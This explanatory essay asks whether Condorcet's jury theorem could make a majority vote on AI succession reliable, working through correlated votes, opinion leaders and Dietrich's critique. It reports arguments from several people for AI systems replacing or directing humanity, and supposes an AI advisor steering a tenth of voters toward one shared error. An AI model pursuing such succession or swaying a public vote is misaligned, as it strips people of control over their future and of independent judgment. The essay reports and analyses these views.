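# Can voters be both independent and competent in a vote on AI succession when they share the same evidence?

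## The vote, the jury theorem and its two premises

AI succession is the idea that AI systems will, or should, take humanity's place in controlling and shaping the future. Humans die out in some versions and live on in others, perhaps in comfort, while AI systems decide where civilisation goes. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) uses "successionism" for the wish that AI replace humanity, and reports that people who work on AI in San Francisco call the second, gentler outcome "handover". Both count as succession here because humans stop directing the future in either case.

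Its defenders start from different places. The economist Robin Hanson argues from evolution in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*. Evolved creatures tend to be wary of rivals who live alongside them but indulgent towards descendants, and future AI systems, which inherit human culture if not human DNA, are on his account descendants in the technical sense of Darwinian theory. Others argue from moral worth. In September 2025 Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, held a symposium in New York on building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. Samuel (2026), in *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, describes attendees who believe that AI systems could become humanity's moral superiors. The blogger Scott Alexander defends a form of handover: Teslo quotes him as willing to let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction, provided people had first satisfied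 themselves that its goals were fully aligned with human interests. And in October 2026 Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader", a bootloader being the small program that starts up a computer's main system. Many readers took him to mean that AI should replace the species, as Torres (2026) notes in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*

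Teslo doubts that successionism is common, and some of its opponents run AI companies. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", as Common Dreams reported in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. When Axios described a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should give up some decisions to superintelligent systems, the company's head, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted to "surrender human free will" to them. Torres, who opposes every version of successionism, also objects to the label, arguing in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that it hides a larger group of people who reject AI heirs but want transformed, posthuman versions of themselves to displace the biological species. That variant would need a separate ballot.

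A popular vote on any of this is hypothetical. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) points out that nobody held a referendum even on deploying today's systems, and *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026) argues that a legitimate democratic process would have to begin with whether to build such machines at all. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, come fairly close to a concrete scheme by proposing a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the AI companies and national governments. But the assembly would consider how fast AI development should go, and it would be a sample of the public, not an electorate. Polls also gather public opinion, but they don't decide anything. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, reports that Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 Americans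 about Silicon Valley's AI utopias and that they did not find them desirable.

The best-known demand for consent is the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Its signatories came from across American politics and included Steve Bannon, who advised Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security advisor (Miotti, *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*). The *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which The News International summarised (2026), sets the same two conditions. Public buy-in is a looser requirement than a vote, and it concerns building superintelligence, which someone could favour while wanting humans to stay in charge of it.

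### The ballot

People might want a vote on succession for two reasons. One is consent, since a change this large should not happen to people who never agreed to it. The other is that a large majority might be evidence, so if two thirds of humanity judged that succession would go well, perhaps that would be a reason to believe it. Only the second reason matters for what follows, and it applies only if the question on the ballot has a right answer.

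Suppose voters choose "yes" or "no" on letting AI systems succeed humanity. "Yes" is correct if succession would leave a future at least as good as one that humans continue to direct, and "no" is correct otherwise. The fact that determines which answer is correct is called the *state*, and voters do not know it. A voter's *competence* is the probability that the voter chooses the correct answer, and a voter is competent if that probability exceeds one half.

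The wording of a ballot question affects whether voters report a preference or make a judgment. In their handbook chapter *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that asking British voters whether they "prefer" to remain in the European Union would collect preferences, while asking whether membership is "better for the UK" would call for a judgment that can be mistaken. (The actual 2016 question used "should", which people can read either way.) The succession ballot calls for a judgment, so a voter who would hate to live under AI rule but thinks the resulting future would be at least as good ought to vote "yes". A question this large may not have a true answer, but the mathematics requires one that doesn't depend on how people vote. This report assumes for now that such an answer exists.

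This section also assumes that people vote for the option they judge correct. They may not, because a voter who cares only about the group reaching the right answer can sometimes make that more likely by voting against his own opinion. A separate literature on strategic voting deals with such cases.

### Condorcet's theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published what is now called Condorcet's jury theorem in 1785. Laplace gave the first formal proof in 1812, but people largely forgot the theorem until Duncan Black rediscovered it in the twentieth century. It concerns a majority vote between two alternatives, one of which is correct, and has two premises. The first, *independence*, is that learning whether some voters are right does not change the probability that others are right. The second, *competence*, is that each voter has the same probability *p*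 of being right, and that *p* is greater than one half.

It follows that the probability of a correct majority rises as the group grows (through odd sizes, to avoid ties) and tends to one as the group grows without bound.

If three voters are each independently right with probability 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two are right with probability 0.432. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648, which is higher than any single voter's probability. With five voters, the majority is right with probability of about 0.683.

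Adding two voters to a group with an odd number of members shows why a larger group is more likely to reach the right result. The new voters can change the result only if the original group split by a single vote and both of them vote against its majority. They then either correct a wrong result or overturn a right one. Because the votes are independent, their probabilities multiply, and after common factors cancel, the ratio of the probability of a correction to that of an error is *p* to 1 − *p*. If *p*, each voter's probability of being right, exceeds one half, every added pair therefore makes the majority more likely to be right.

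The second conclusion follows from the law of large numbers. Over many independent trials, the share of successes settles close to the probability of success. Each vote is like the toss of a coin weighted towards the right answer. If the coin has a 51 per cent chance of landing right, then over a very large number of tosses the share of right results will almost certainly be close enough to 51 per cent to exceed 50, making the majority correct.

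When each voter's competence is 0.51, the majority is highly reliable only in a large group. It is right with a probability of about 0.58 with 101 voters and about 0.98 with 10,001. For 100,000 voters, Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (2012) gives a probability of about 0.99999999987, or one chance of error in roughly eight billion. The expected number of correct votes is then 51,000, and the typical deviation from that number (the standard deviation) is only about 158. For the majority to be wrong, the count would have to fall short by more than 1,000, which is over six standard deviations.

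More generally, the expected winning margin grows in proportion to the number of voters, while the typical deviation grows only with its square root. Independence guarantees this slower growth, because when voters err separately, one voter's mistake tends to offset another's lucky guess. Without independence, this offsetting may not happen. If 100,000 people all copied the same neighbour, whose competence was 0.51, each would still have a competence of 0.51, but the count of correct votes would be either 100,000 or zero, and the majority would be right with probability 0.51.

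The requirement that all voters be equally competent is less important, but it can't simply be dropped. If each new voter's competence exceeds one half by an amount that shrinks towards zero fast enough, the majority's accuracy can fall as the group grows, and can tend to one half. Paroush showed this in 1998, and also showed that accuracy still tends to one if every voter's competence exceeds one half by at least some fixed margin. Even then, accuracy may not rise every time the group grows.

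For a vote on succession, the theorem seems to require showing only that ordinary people do slightly better than a coin toss, not that they understand machine minds or the long-run future. With billions of voters, the majority would then almost certainly be right. Dietrich and Spiekermann regard this as a reason for suspicion. If the second conclusion applied directly, modern democracies would be essentially infallible whenever they settled a factual question between two options, and they plainly aren't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) even suggests that theorems with this conclusion might count as arguments against their own premises.

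### Independent given what?

Independence is always relative to what one already knows. The version above, in which one knows nothing in advance, fails because each voter's chance of being right depends on which answer is correct. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that "yes" is correct, and that people like new technology, so each voter says "yes" with probability 0.9 whatever the truth is, without talking to the others. Each voter is right with probability 0.9 if "yes" is correct and 0.1 if "no" is, which averages out at 0.74 and looks like respectable competence. But learning that one voter was right makes it more likely that "yes" is correct, and so raises the probability that the next voter is right from 0.74 to about 0.88.

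A "yes" majority in this electorate would also be worthless as evidence, because it would turn up in either case.

The usual solution is to hold fixed the state, meaning which answer is correct. Voters are then independent if, once we know the state, we learn nothing more about how some of them voted by finding out how others did. They are competent if each is more likely to be right than wrong when "yes" is correct, and also when "no" is. Dietrich and Spiekermann picture a "predictor coin" whose shape depends on the state and is always biased towards the truth. Someone can learn about the coin's shape by watching the tosses only if they don't already know the state. The technology enthusiasts fail the new competence test, since they are nearly always wrong when "no" is correct. For voters who pass both tests, the theorem still holds, so in a huge electorate a "yes" majority would be nearly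 impossible if "no" were correct.

Fixing the state is still not enough, because voters have more in common than the question in front of them. A simple diagram of causes, with arrows for influence, looks like this:

State → shared evidence → vote 1, vote 2, vote 3 and so on

The truth about succession has some effect on the evidence that exists now, such as how AI systems behave in tests or what researchers find inside them. That evidence reaches many voters, through a news report or an AI system's answer to a question, and influences each of their votes. The votes are therefore linked, even though no vote influences another. Anything that influences more than one vote is a *common cause*.

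The philosopher Hans Reichenbach set out the common cause principle in 1956. According to this principle, if two things are statistically dependent but neither affects the other, the dependence is due to common causes and disappears once we hold those causes fixed.

In Dietrich and Spiekermann's example, a government asks a panel of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, and prevents all contact between them. The economists still read the same published figures, and if those figures make the banks look healthier than they are, most reasonable economists will be wrong. They may also share a theory, such as the assumption that certain credit derivatives seldom fall in price at the same time. The weather can also link their judgments by giving them all headaches, even though a headache has no bearing on whether a recession is coming. Only influences that reach a single economist,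 such as a quarrel at home, leave the others' chances of being right unchanged.

In some cases the common cause also affects the state voters are judging. If Londoners look out of their windows to guess whether the streets are wet in Windsor, the same weather affects both what they see and the streets in Windsor. Succession could be similar, since the choices of a few AI companies might affect both how good an AI-directed future would be and what voters hear about it.

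A secret ballot makes votes causally independent. No voter can see another's choice, so no vote can cause another, even if people argued for months beforehand. But secrecy does not ensure that votes are statistically independent, meaning that learning about one vote should not change one's expectations about the next. If ten thousand people watched the same misleading documentary and then voted in secret, their votes would be causally independent, but they would have a strong tendency to be wrong together.

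Suppose someone who knows the correct answer tells you that ninety-nine of a hundred voters got it wrong. Almost anyone would suspect that something misled those voters and probably misled the hundredth too. But if the votes are independent given the state, the ninety-nine errors are irrelevant, and the hundredth voter is as likely to be right as you thought before.

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this happens. With the state held fixed, the shared evidence is sound with probability 0.8 and misleading with probability 0.2. Each voter is right with probability 0.7 if the evidence is sound and 0.3 if it is misleading. Before it is known whether any voter was right, each is right with probability 0.62, well above the 0.5 needed for competence. After one known error, the probability for any other voter falls to about 0.55, because the error makes misleading evidence more likely.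 After two, it is about 0.47, so a third voter is more likely to be wrong than right. After ninety-nine, it is practically 0.3, even though no voter has influenced another.

Votes are independent again if we hold fixed the evidence as well as the state, because once we know that the evidence is misleading, we learn nothing more from the ninety-nine errors. But each voter's probability of being right then changes from 0.62 to either 0.7, if the evidence is sound, or 0.3, if it is misleading. Franz Dietrich has argued that in realistic cases nothing we could hold fixed will justify both premises at once. The claims that voters are independent and that they are competent are therefore incomplete until we specify what they are conditional on, and the theorem applies only if both are conditional on the same thing. To conclude that a large majority for succession is almost certainly right, we would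 have to specify which probabilities must exceed one half, and what those probabilities are conditional on.

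## The view that majorities stay reliable when votes are only weakly correlated

Few people who defend majority rule with Condorcet's theorem think that voters are strictly independent. Voters talk to each other and read the same news, so a theorem that required strict independence would not apply to any real election. These defenders argue that dependence comes in degrees. If one voter's being right is only weakly correlated with another's, most mistakes still offset each other, and a large majority is still good evidence that its choice is right.

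Defending this view requires a philosophical account of which kinds of influence make voters dependent and whether influence can help them. It also requires calculating how dependent votes can be before the majority becomes unreliable.

### Persuasion and copying

The philosophical argument grew out of a dispute about Rousseau. Ladha and Miller (1996), in *Political Discourse, Factions, and the General Will*, recall that Bernard Grofman and Scott Feld used Condorcet's theorem in 1988 to support Rousseau's idea of a general will, which critics thought romantic or even mystical. Grofman and Feld took independence to mean that each voter reaches a choice without group deliberation. John Rawls had concluded in 1971 that the theorem's simple reasoning does not apply to real voters, because discussion influences everyone's views. On either account, a long public debate about AI succession would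 ruin the later vote's value as evidence.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron disagreed. In a 1989 reply to Grofman and Feld, quoted in Estlund's *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (1994), he held that voters lose their independence when one of them chooses an option just because another did, but not when they are persuaded by an argument. Suppose a thousand people hear the argument that an AI system, having no tribe of its own, would steer the future more fairly than humans do. Each of them checks it against what he already believes, and some accept it while others don't. The argument may have changed how competent they all are, perhaps in the same direction, but Waldron would still count them as independent. In his view, independence concerns what happens when people exercise their competence, and these people exercise it separately, whereas a man who votes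 "yes" just because his neighbour did doesn't exercise his at all.

Waldron's condition explains why debate need not ruin a vote, and it fits how most people distinguish being convinced from following the crowd. But the condition is only causal, so the ten thousand viewers of the misleading documentary satisfy it. Waldron can reply that the documentary lowered their competence, not their independence. That reply is consistent, but it shifts the problem to the competence premise, since the viewers may now be more likely to be wrong than right.

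Estlund makes a bolder claim, that voters can defer to the same source, become more competent by doing so, and remain independent even in the statistical sense. He calls such a source an *opinion leader*, and assumes for simplicity that the leader doesn't vote. Some deference plainly does destroy independence, as when everyone copies the same neighbour. Estlund's counterexample has two voters, A and B, who follow a leader less slavishly. It assigns these probabilities:

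| | Both voters right | Only A right | Only B right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader right | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Leader wrong | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

The leader is right with probability 0.8. Each of the two voters is right with probability 0.6 and agrees with the leader with probability 0.6. Both voters are right with probability 0.36, which is 0.6 times 0.6, so learning that one is right doesn't change the probability that the other is. Estlund compares this with a case in which the same two voters ignore the leader and are each right with probability 0.55. They would then agree with him 53 per cent of the time by coincidence. Deference has raised their competence from 0.55 to 0.6 without making them less independent of each other.

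This is possible because the voters choose well when to disagree. Estlund imagines someone who votes with the editorials of the *New York Times* seven times out of ten. If the paper is right with probability 0.7 and the reader picks his three disagreements at random, his competence is 0.58. Estlund calls this blind partial deference, and it violates independence. His general rule is that deference is harmless only if a voter's competence is at least as high as his rate of agreement with the leader (where that rate is one half or more), so this reader would need a competence of at least 0.7. He could reach it by noticing the paper's blind spots, or the commercial pressures on its opinions, and disagreeing with it in those cases. Someone who asked a company's AI system about AI succession would likewise have to know where its answers were least trustworthy.

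Estlund's example doesn't extend to large groups. When the leader is right, the two voters tend to be right in different cases, and exactly one of them is right in 48 of every 80. When the leader is wrong, they are either both right or both wrong. These two tendencies cancel, so the overall figure is 0.36. This pattern can't hold between every pair of voters in a large group, and the numbers in the table imply that at most four voters could all be related to each other, and to the leader, as A and B are. The problem is general, because the share of voters who are right hardly varies among millions of independent voters, so it must be about the same whether the leader is right or wrong. The average voter's chance of being right is then almost unconnected with the leader's, which leaves very little room for deference.

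Estlund's other point, that following a good source can make a voter more competent, still holds. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he continued to hold that common influences don't necessarily rule out independence, and his doubts about the theorem were mainly about competence. But anyone defending the reliability of majorities in a large electorate has to accept that votes are somewhat dependent and measure how much.

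### How much a correlated vote varies

Ladha (1991), in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech and Correlated Votes*, published as a journal article in 1992, treated dependence as a quantity, using *pairwise correlation* to measure how strongly one voter's being right goes with another's. For two voters who are each right with probability *p*, the correlation is (*q* − *p*²) / (*p*(1 − *p*)), where *q* is the probability that both are right. If *p* is 0.6, then *q* is 0.36 when the voters are independent, which gives a correlation of 0, and 0.6 when they are always right or wrong together, which gives a correlation of 1. If *q* is 0.372, the correlation is 0.05, which few people would notice in a pair of acquaintances.

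According to Kaniovski (2008), *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, Ladha obtained an upper bound on the average of positive correlations, below which both conclusions of Condorcet's theorem follow. Because the bound applies to the average over all pairs of voters, it is much easier to satisfy than strict independence. Husbands and wives, and even whole villages, may vote alike as long as the votes of most pairs are nearly uncorrelated.

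To see what correlation does to a majority, consider the share of voters who are right. Its average is *p*. Its variance, which measures how far it typically strays from that average, is built from the separate variation of each vote and the shared variation of each pair. With *n* voters, equal competence *p* and average correlation *c*, the variance of the share is

*p*(1 − *p*) × [1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)*c*].

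As the electorate grows, the terms with 1/*n* vanish and the variance approaches *p*(1 − *p*)*c*. *Extending the Condorcet Jury Theorem to a general dependent jury* (Peleg and Zamir, 2010) proves this for voters who are statistically interchangeable. Without correlation, the variance would shrink to zero, and the majority's reliability in Condorcet's theorem depends on that.

If voters are independent and each has competence *p*, the share who are right has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*) divided by the number of voters. In a very large electorate whose votes have correlation *c*, that share varies as much as it would among 1/*c* independent voters. At a correlation of 0.05 that is 20 voters, whether a million people vote or eight billion. Suppose a million voters each have a competence of 0.6. If they are independent, the share who are right typically differs from 60 per cent by about a twentieth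 of a percentage point. At a correlation of 0.05 it typically differs by about 11 points, so it falls below half quite often.

A much smaller correlation does similar damage when voters are barely competent. If each voter has a 0.51 probability of being right and the correlation between any two votes is 0.001, the vote share in an electorate of billions varies about as much as it would among 1,000 independent voters. If that variation follows a bell curve, the majority is right with a probability of only about 0.74.

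### When a majority still beats a single voter

Still, 0.74 is much better than 0.51, so defenders of the view can give up the claim that a majority is almost certainly right and still hold that it is more reliable than one of its members. A simple version of Ladha's condition shows when this is guaranteed.

It rests on the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, which applies to any varying quantity, whatever the shape of its distribution. If the quantity has variance *V*, the probability that it falls short of its average by *d* or more is at most *V*/(*V* + *d*²). Here the quantity is the share of voters who are right. Its average is *p*, and the majority fails only if the share drops to one half or below, a shortfall of at least *p* − ½. The majority is therefore wrong with a probability of at most

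*V*/(*V* + (*p* − ½)²).

A single voter is wrong with probability 1 − *p*. The majority is sure to do better if the bound is smaller than that, which after rearrangement means that *pV* must be smaller than (1 − *p*)(*p* − ½)². In a very large electorate *V* is *p*(1 − *p*)*c*. Putting this in and cancelling leaves the condition

*c* < ((*p* − ½)/*p*)².

The limit on the correlation is 0.028 for a competence of 0.6 and 0.14 for a competence of 0.8. At a correlation of 0.02, a majority of voters with a competence of 0.6 is right with a probability of at least 0.676. This guarantee holds wherever the correlation comes from, which is the best feature of the argument. Gossip, newspapers, AI systems and shared schooling can all contribute, so long as the total stays under the limit. But the limit falls steeply as voters become less competent, to about 0.0004 at a competence of 0.51.

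The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a majority may be reliable even when the correlation is far above the limit. In the earlier example of evidence that may be sound or misleading, the correlation between voters is about 0.11, roughly three times the limit for voters with a competence of 0.62. Yet the majority of a very large group of these voters is almost certain to be right when the evidence is sound, so it is right with probability about 0.8.

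Above the limit, the size of the correlation doesn't determine how reliable the majority is. For example, a large electorate might face hard and easy questions equally often, with a voter competence of 0.49 on the hard ones and 0.71 on the easy ones. The average competence is then 0.6 and the correlation is about 0.05. The majority gets practically every easy question right and practically every hard one wrong, so it is right about half the time. If competence is instead 0.51 on three fifths of questions and 0.735 on the rest, the average is still 0.6 and the correlation still about 0.05, but the majority is practically always right.

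Kaniovski makes the same point in general terms. Individual competence and pairwise correlation together do not determine the probability of a correct majority, because they leave open how three or more voters vary together. He models this in two ways. If voters have no dependence beyond what shows up in pairs, positive correlation makes the majority less accurate, and enlarging a small group can make it worse. With a competence of 0.6 and a correlation of 0.3, the majority in a group of three is right with a probability of about 0.605, but in a group of five the probability is only 0.579, lower than for one voter alone. In his other model, which stays as close as possible to the case of independent votes, correlation does not affect the majority's accuracy. Neither model is much of a guide to a national electorate. In the first, for example, the correlation among a million voters can't exceed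 about two in a million, so the model can't represent the influence of a television station that half the country watches.

Ladha studied more specific patterns of dependence in *Information Pooling through Majority-Rule Voting* (1995), as Sven Berg had done for similar patterns two years earlier. Both used urn models. Suppose an urn holds six white balls for right votes and four black ones for wrong votes. Each voter draws a ball, votes accordingly, and puts it back with another ball of the same colour. Each vote therefore makes the next one slightly more likely to match it, which is a crude model of opinions spreading by contagion. Before any ball is drawn, each voter still has a 0.6 chance of being right. The correlation between votes is one eleventh, and the accuracy of a very large majority is about 0.75.

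The result is typical of this kind of urn. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, reports that under such contagion (technically a Pólya-Eggenberger process) the group remains more reliable than an individual, but its accuracy does not tend to one. Berg and Ladha found that accuracy does tend to one in the *hypergeometric* case, where voters keep the balls they draw. Each right vote then leaves fewer white balls for the others, so mistakes offset each other even better than under independence. There is no obvious reason why opinions about AI would behave like that.

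Peleg and Zamir add an upper limit on the correlation, 1 − 1/(2*p*) for competence *p*, above which no pattern of dependence lets the majority's accuracy tend to one. The limit is one sixth for a competence of 0.6 and about 0.02 for a competence of 0.51. A correlation below this limit doesn't guarantee success either, since for every permitted combination of competence and correlation short of perfect competence, they construct an electorate whose accuracy doesn't tend to one.

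### Influence that stays local

In the cases so far, the correlation between voters stays the same however many people vote. Pivato's theorem, probably the strongest result on this side of the argument, covers electorates in which the correlation changes as more people vote. If the average covariance between voters tends to zero as the electorate grows, and voters are on average competent enough, the probability of a correct majority tends to one. (Correlation is covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, so for present purposes the two tend to zero together.) The theorem also covers other voting rules, such as choosing the most popular of several options or the average of many estimates. It allows voters to become less competent as their numbers grow, provided the decline is slow. Competence might decline in this way if a fixed budget for informing the public had to reach more people.

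The average correlation between votes can approach zero even when every voter is strongly influenced by somebody, because the number of pairs in an electorate grows much faster than the number of friendships. Suppose that each of ten million voters has 500 acquaintances, with a correlation of 0.3 between acquaintances and none between strangers. Each voter belongs to nearly ten million pairs, but only 500 of them are correlated, so the average correlation is about 0.000015. The vote share then varies about as much as it would with 66,000 independent voters, and even with a competence of 0.51 the majority is almost certain to be right.

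Pivato proves results of this type for social networks, where the condition is roughly that the network is not too richly connected. He also considers deliberation, using a model by the statistician Morris DeGroot in which people repeatedly replace their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions of those they listen to. A society that satisfies the condition before deliberating still satisfies it afterwards, as long as no individual is too influential. This gives a mathematical basis to some of what Waldron wanted. People can argue about succession with family and colleagues for months, change their minds repeatedly, and still form a reliable majority.

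If a source reaches a fixed share of the whole electorate, the average correlation between votes does not shrink as the electorate grows. Suppose 30 per cent of voters adopt one source's answer, and the source is as competent as they are. The chance that two randomly chosen voters are both followers is 0.3 times 0.3, or 0.09, and two followers are always right or wrong together. The average correlation is therefore 0.09 even if everyone else votes independently. It is the same for a thousand voters as for a billion, because the number of correlated pairs grows as fast as the total number of pairs.

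More sources help, but only in proportion to their number. If everyone follows one of fifty equally popular outlets, and the outlets err independently, the average correlation between votes is one fiftieth, and the vote share among a billion voters varies as much as it would among fifty independent voters. The correlation would approach zero only if the number of outlets kept growing with the population.

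### Following a leader

Majorities can stay reliable even when the correlation between votes doesn't vanish, as the example of the easier and harder questions showed. In *Modelling Dependence in Simple and Indirect Majority Systems* (1989), Boland, Proschan and Tong worked out exactly how much voters can follow a single source before the majority stops being reliable. In their model, each voter follows an opinion leader with some fixed probability *f* and otherwise decides independently. The leader and the voters who decide independently all have the same competence *p*.

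The majority's accuracy then depends on what happens when the leader is wrong. The followers are wrong too, and the only right votes come from the share 1 − *f* who decide for themselves, of whom a fraction *p* are right. In a very large electorate these voters outvote everyone else if (1 − *f*)*p* exceeds one half, that is, if

*f* < 1 − 1/(2*p*).

Below this threshold, the majority is right whatever the leader thinks, so its accuracy tends to one. Above it, the majority is right exactly when the leader is, so millions of votes are no better evidence than the leader's opinion alone.

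With a competence of 0.6, the threshold is one in six. If 10 per cent of voters follow a leader who is wrong, 54 per cent of all votes are still right. If 20 per cent follow the leader, only 48 per cent are right. Raising the share of followers from 10 to 20 per cent therefore makes a practically infallible electorate as fallible as the leader.

| Competence | Chance of following above which the majority only repeats the leader | Correlation between voters at that point |
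|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.020 | 0.0004 |
| 0.6 | 0.167 | 0.028 |
| 0.7 | 0.286 | 0.082 |
| 0.8 | 0.375 | 0.141 |

The correlations in the last column equal the limits from the Chebyshev inequality. In this model the correlation between two voters is *f*², and squaring the threshold for *f* gives ((*p* − ½)/*p*)². The limit is exact when the dependence comes from one leader of ordinary competence, and if the correlation is above it, a majority is no better than one voter. Under other kinds of dependence, a majority can do well even when the correlation is far above the limit.

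The model is pessimistic in one respect, because people usually follow leaders whom they think better informed than themselves. If unaided voters have a competence of 0.6 and a fifth of them follow a leader with a competence of 0.9, the majority is right with probability 0.9. That is better than a voter would do unaided, and it may be the best case for trusting a public that listens to experts. Yet the same electorate would almost certainly have been right if it had ignored the leader, even though he knew more than any voter. A reliable leader also gives sensible people a good reason to follow him, which makes it more likely that too many will. *Are good leaders truly good?*, a 2023 article in *Analysis*, similarly concludes that the jury theorem can fail if the leader's opinions are reliable, and calls this paradoxical.

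The title of Ladha's paper links correlated votes to free speech, and the leader model shows how the two are connected. Where people can publish and hear competing opinions, followers are likely to be spread over more sources, and sources that err independently can offset each other's errors. Suppose 30 per cent of an electorate with a competence of 0.6 follows leaders of the same competence. If they all follow one leader, the majority is right with probability 0.6. If they are split evenly between two leaders who err independently, the majority is wrong only when both leaders are, so it is right with probability 0.84. With three such leaders, the probability is about 0.94.

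The argument supports a variety of sources, and free speech only as a means to it. People who are free to consult any source may all choose the same one, and ten newspapers that rely on one news agency count as a single source whenever the agency is wrong.

### What the view needs from a vote on AI

A majority on AI succession would be reliable in this way only if voters' mistakes were mostly local. A town whose most respected doctor is enthusiastic about AI may vote "yes" as a bloc, and so may an online group with thousands of members, but neither would do much harm in an electorate of billions. The danger is a mistake that reaches a fixed share of all voters. An AI system that advised a tenth of humanity on the question could spread one even if it worded every answer differently and held every conversation in private. Nobody in that tenth would be copying another person's vote, many would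 feel with some justification that they had thought the matter through, and all would pass Waldron's test.

Researchers could check whether that share is really a tenth by studying where people get their views. Voters' competence is harder to establish, and it determines how much shared influence a majority can tolerate. If people judge succession correctly with probability 0.8, more than a third of them could follow a single source and the majority would stay reliable, but at 0.6 only a sixth could.

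Neither figure seems especially likely for a question that nobody has faced before and that specialists disagree on. If voters are only slightly better than a coin toss, with a competence of 0.51, a single source that one voter in fifty follows is enough to decide the result. On a question about AI, a popular chatbot or one widely reported safety test could easily have that much influence.

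## The view that the two premises cannot be justified together

People who defend majorities whose votes are only weakly correlated assume that we can know how competent voters are, and then calculate how much dependence that competence can offset. In *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, Dietrich (2008) argues that there is a problem before any such calculation, because the usual defences of competence and independence rely on different meanings of "probability". Under either meaning, only one of the premises is justified, but the theorem needs both to be justified under the same meaning.

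### An argument that seems to secure both premises

Dietrich begins with an argument for judges' competence that he calls tempting but sloppy. Judges vote on whether to convict a defendant, and "convict" is correct if the defendant committed the crime. Any judge can be fooled in a particular case, for instance when an innocent man shouts "I am guilty" to protect the real murderer. But such cases are rare, so each judge is right more often than wrong across all criminal trials, and is therefore competent.

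The judges have also heard the same witnesses and discussed the case together, which makes them likely to vote alike. But once we know exactly what evidence they heard and how the discussion went, nothing else could link one vote to another, since the judges don't see each other's ballots. The judges are therefore independent, and a large enough court would be practically infallible.

This argument uses "probability" in two senses. For competence, it means a judge's success rate over many trials with different evidence, while for independence it means the judge's chance of being right in a single trial with fixed evidence. A judge who is right in 80 per cent of all trials might have only a 10 per cent chance of being right when an innocent man confesses. The theorem multiplies the voters' probabilities together, which makes no sense if they are justified as rates over many trials but treated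 as chances within one.

It is easy to make the same mistake about AI succession by combining two claims that could both be true. The claim that people usually judge new technology sensibly is about many questions. The claim that each person makes up his own mind, once we allow for everything they have all read and heard, is about a single question.

To keep the two meanings apart, Dietrich defines a *decision problem* as the state together with the circumstances in which people vote, meaning all the common causes of their votes, whether or not those causes bear on the correct answer. The definition leaves out anything that affects only one voter, such as a bad night's sleep. If it included these private influences, the decision problem might determine every vote, and no randomness would remain for a theorem about probabilities to describe.

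### When the decision problem is fixed

The fixed-problem version of the theorem, as Dietrich calls it, concerns a single decision problem with one correct answer and one set of circumstances. A voter's *problem-specific competence* is the probability that he votes correctly on that problem. If votes are independent and the voters' average competence on the problem exceeds one half, the probability of a correct majority approaches one as the number of voters grows.

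Independence is defensible here because the common causes are all fixed, and by Reichenbach's principle votes that don't influence one another are then no longer linked. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann 2013) adds the condition that the state must not depend on the voters' opinions or on their private evidence in certain ways. This condition can fail when depositors predict a run on a bank, because if enough of them predict one, their prediction may cause it.

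In their other example, two intelligence agents each watch a different suspect, and the suspects will meet if and only if both leave home at noon. If we know that there will be no meeting but the first agent expects one, the first suspect must have left home. The second must then have stayed in, so the agent watching him will not expect a meeting. Fixing the state therefore links opinions that were otherwise unrelated. The succession ballot could violate the condition if how well AI systems would treat humans depended on what humans thought of them.

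Fixing the problem also leaves very little to chance. If all the relevant evidence is shared and a voter is perfectly rational, his vote is already determined, and random influences such as a poor night's sleep can't change it. His competence on the problem is therefore either one or zero. Independence then holds trivially, because nobody can learn anything from a vote that was certain in advance. But a million such voters who interpret the evidence in the same way are no more informative than one.

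Competence is the doubtful premise when the problem is fixed. Dietrich thinks that most problems are not misleading, so voters are competent on most of them, but that we can't tell whether they are competent on this one. Circumstances are misleading when they suggest the opposite of the truth, so we would have to know the truth to recognise them as misleading.

An observer can often see which answer the circumstances suggest. If the case against a defendant looks strong, he might predict that nine out of ten judges will vote to convict. Their competence is then 0.9 if the defendant is guilty and 0.1 if he is innocent, and the observer can't tell which figure is right without settling the question that the judges are voting on. In an example from Dietrich and Spiekermann's handbook chapter, a security camera filmed the murderer, who looks exactly like the innocent defendant. A juror who pays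 attention to the evidence is almost certain to be wrong, and more likely to be wrong than one who daydreams.

Dietrich suggests that finding out whether voters are competent on a problem might be even harder than finding the correct answer. The two tasks are equally hard for an observer who knows which way voters lean, because if most voters are inclined to vote "yes", they are competent exactly when "yes" is correct.

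### When the decision problem varies

Dietrich's variable-problem version treats the decision problem as drawn at random from a *reference class*, the set of problems (all criminal trials, for example) over which we count a voter's correct answers. This approach is natural for someone deciding whether to write majority rule into a constitution, who needs to know how it will perform across all the decisions people will make with it. The state now varies too, so voters have to be competent whichever answer is correct.

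Competence in this sense is plausible. We could invent a class of problems on which a voter does terribly by including only those he gets wrong, but no real court hears only misleading cases. Dietrich adds that systematic incompetence would not last, since a voter who noticed that he was usually wrong could start voting against his own judgment and become usually right. This only works if voters learn the correct answers afterwards, as weather forecasters do, and someone who misjudges AI succession may never learn that he was wrong.

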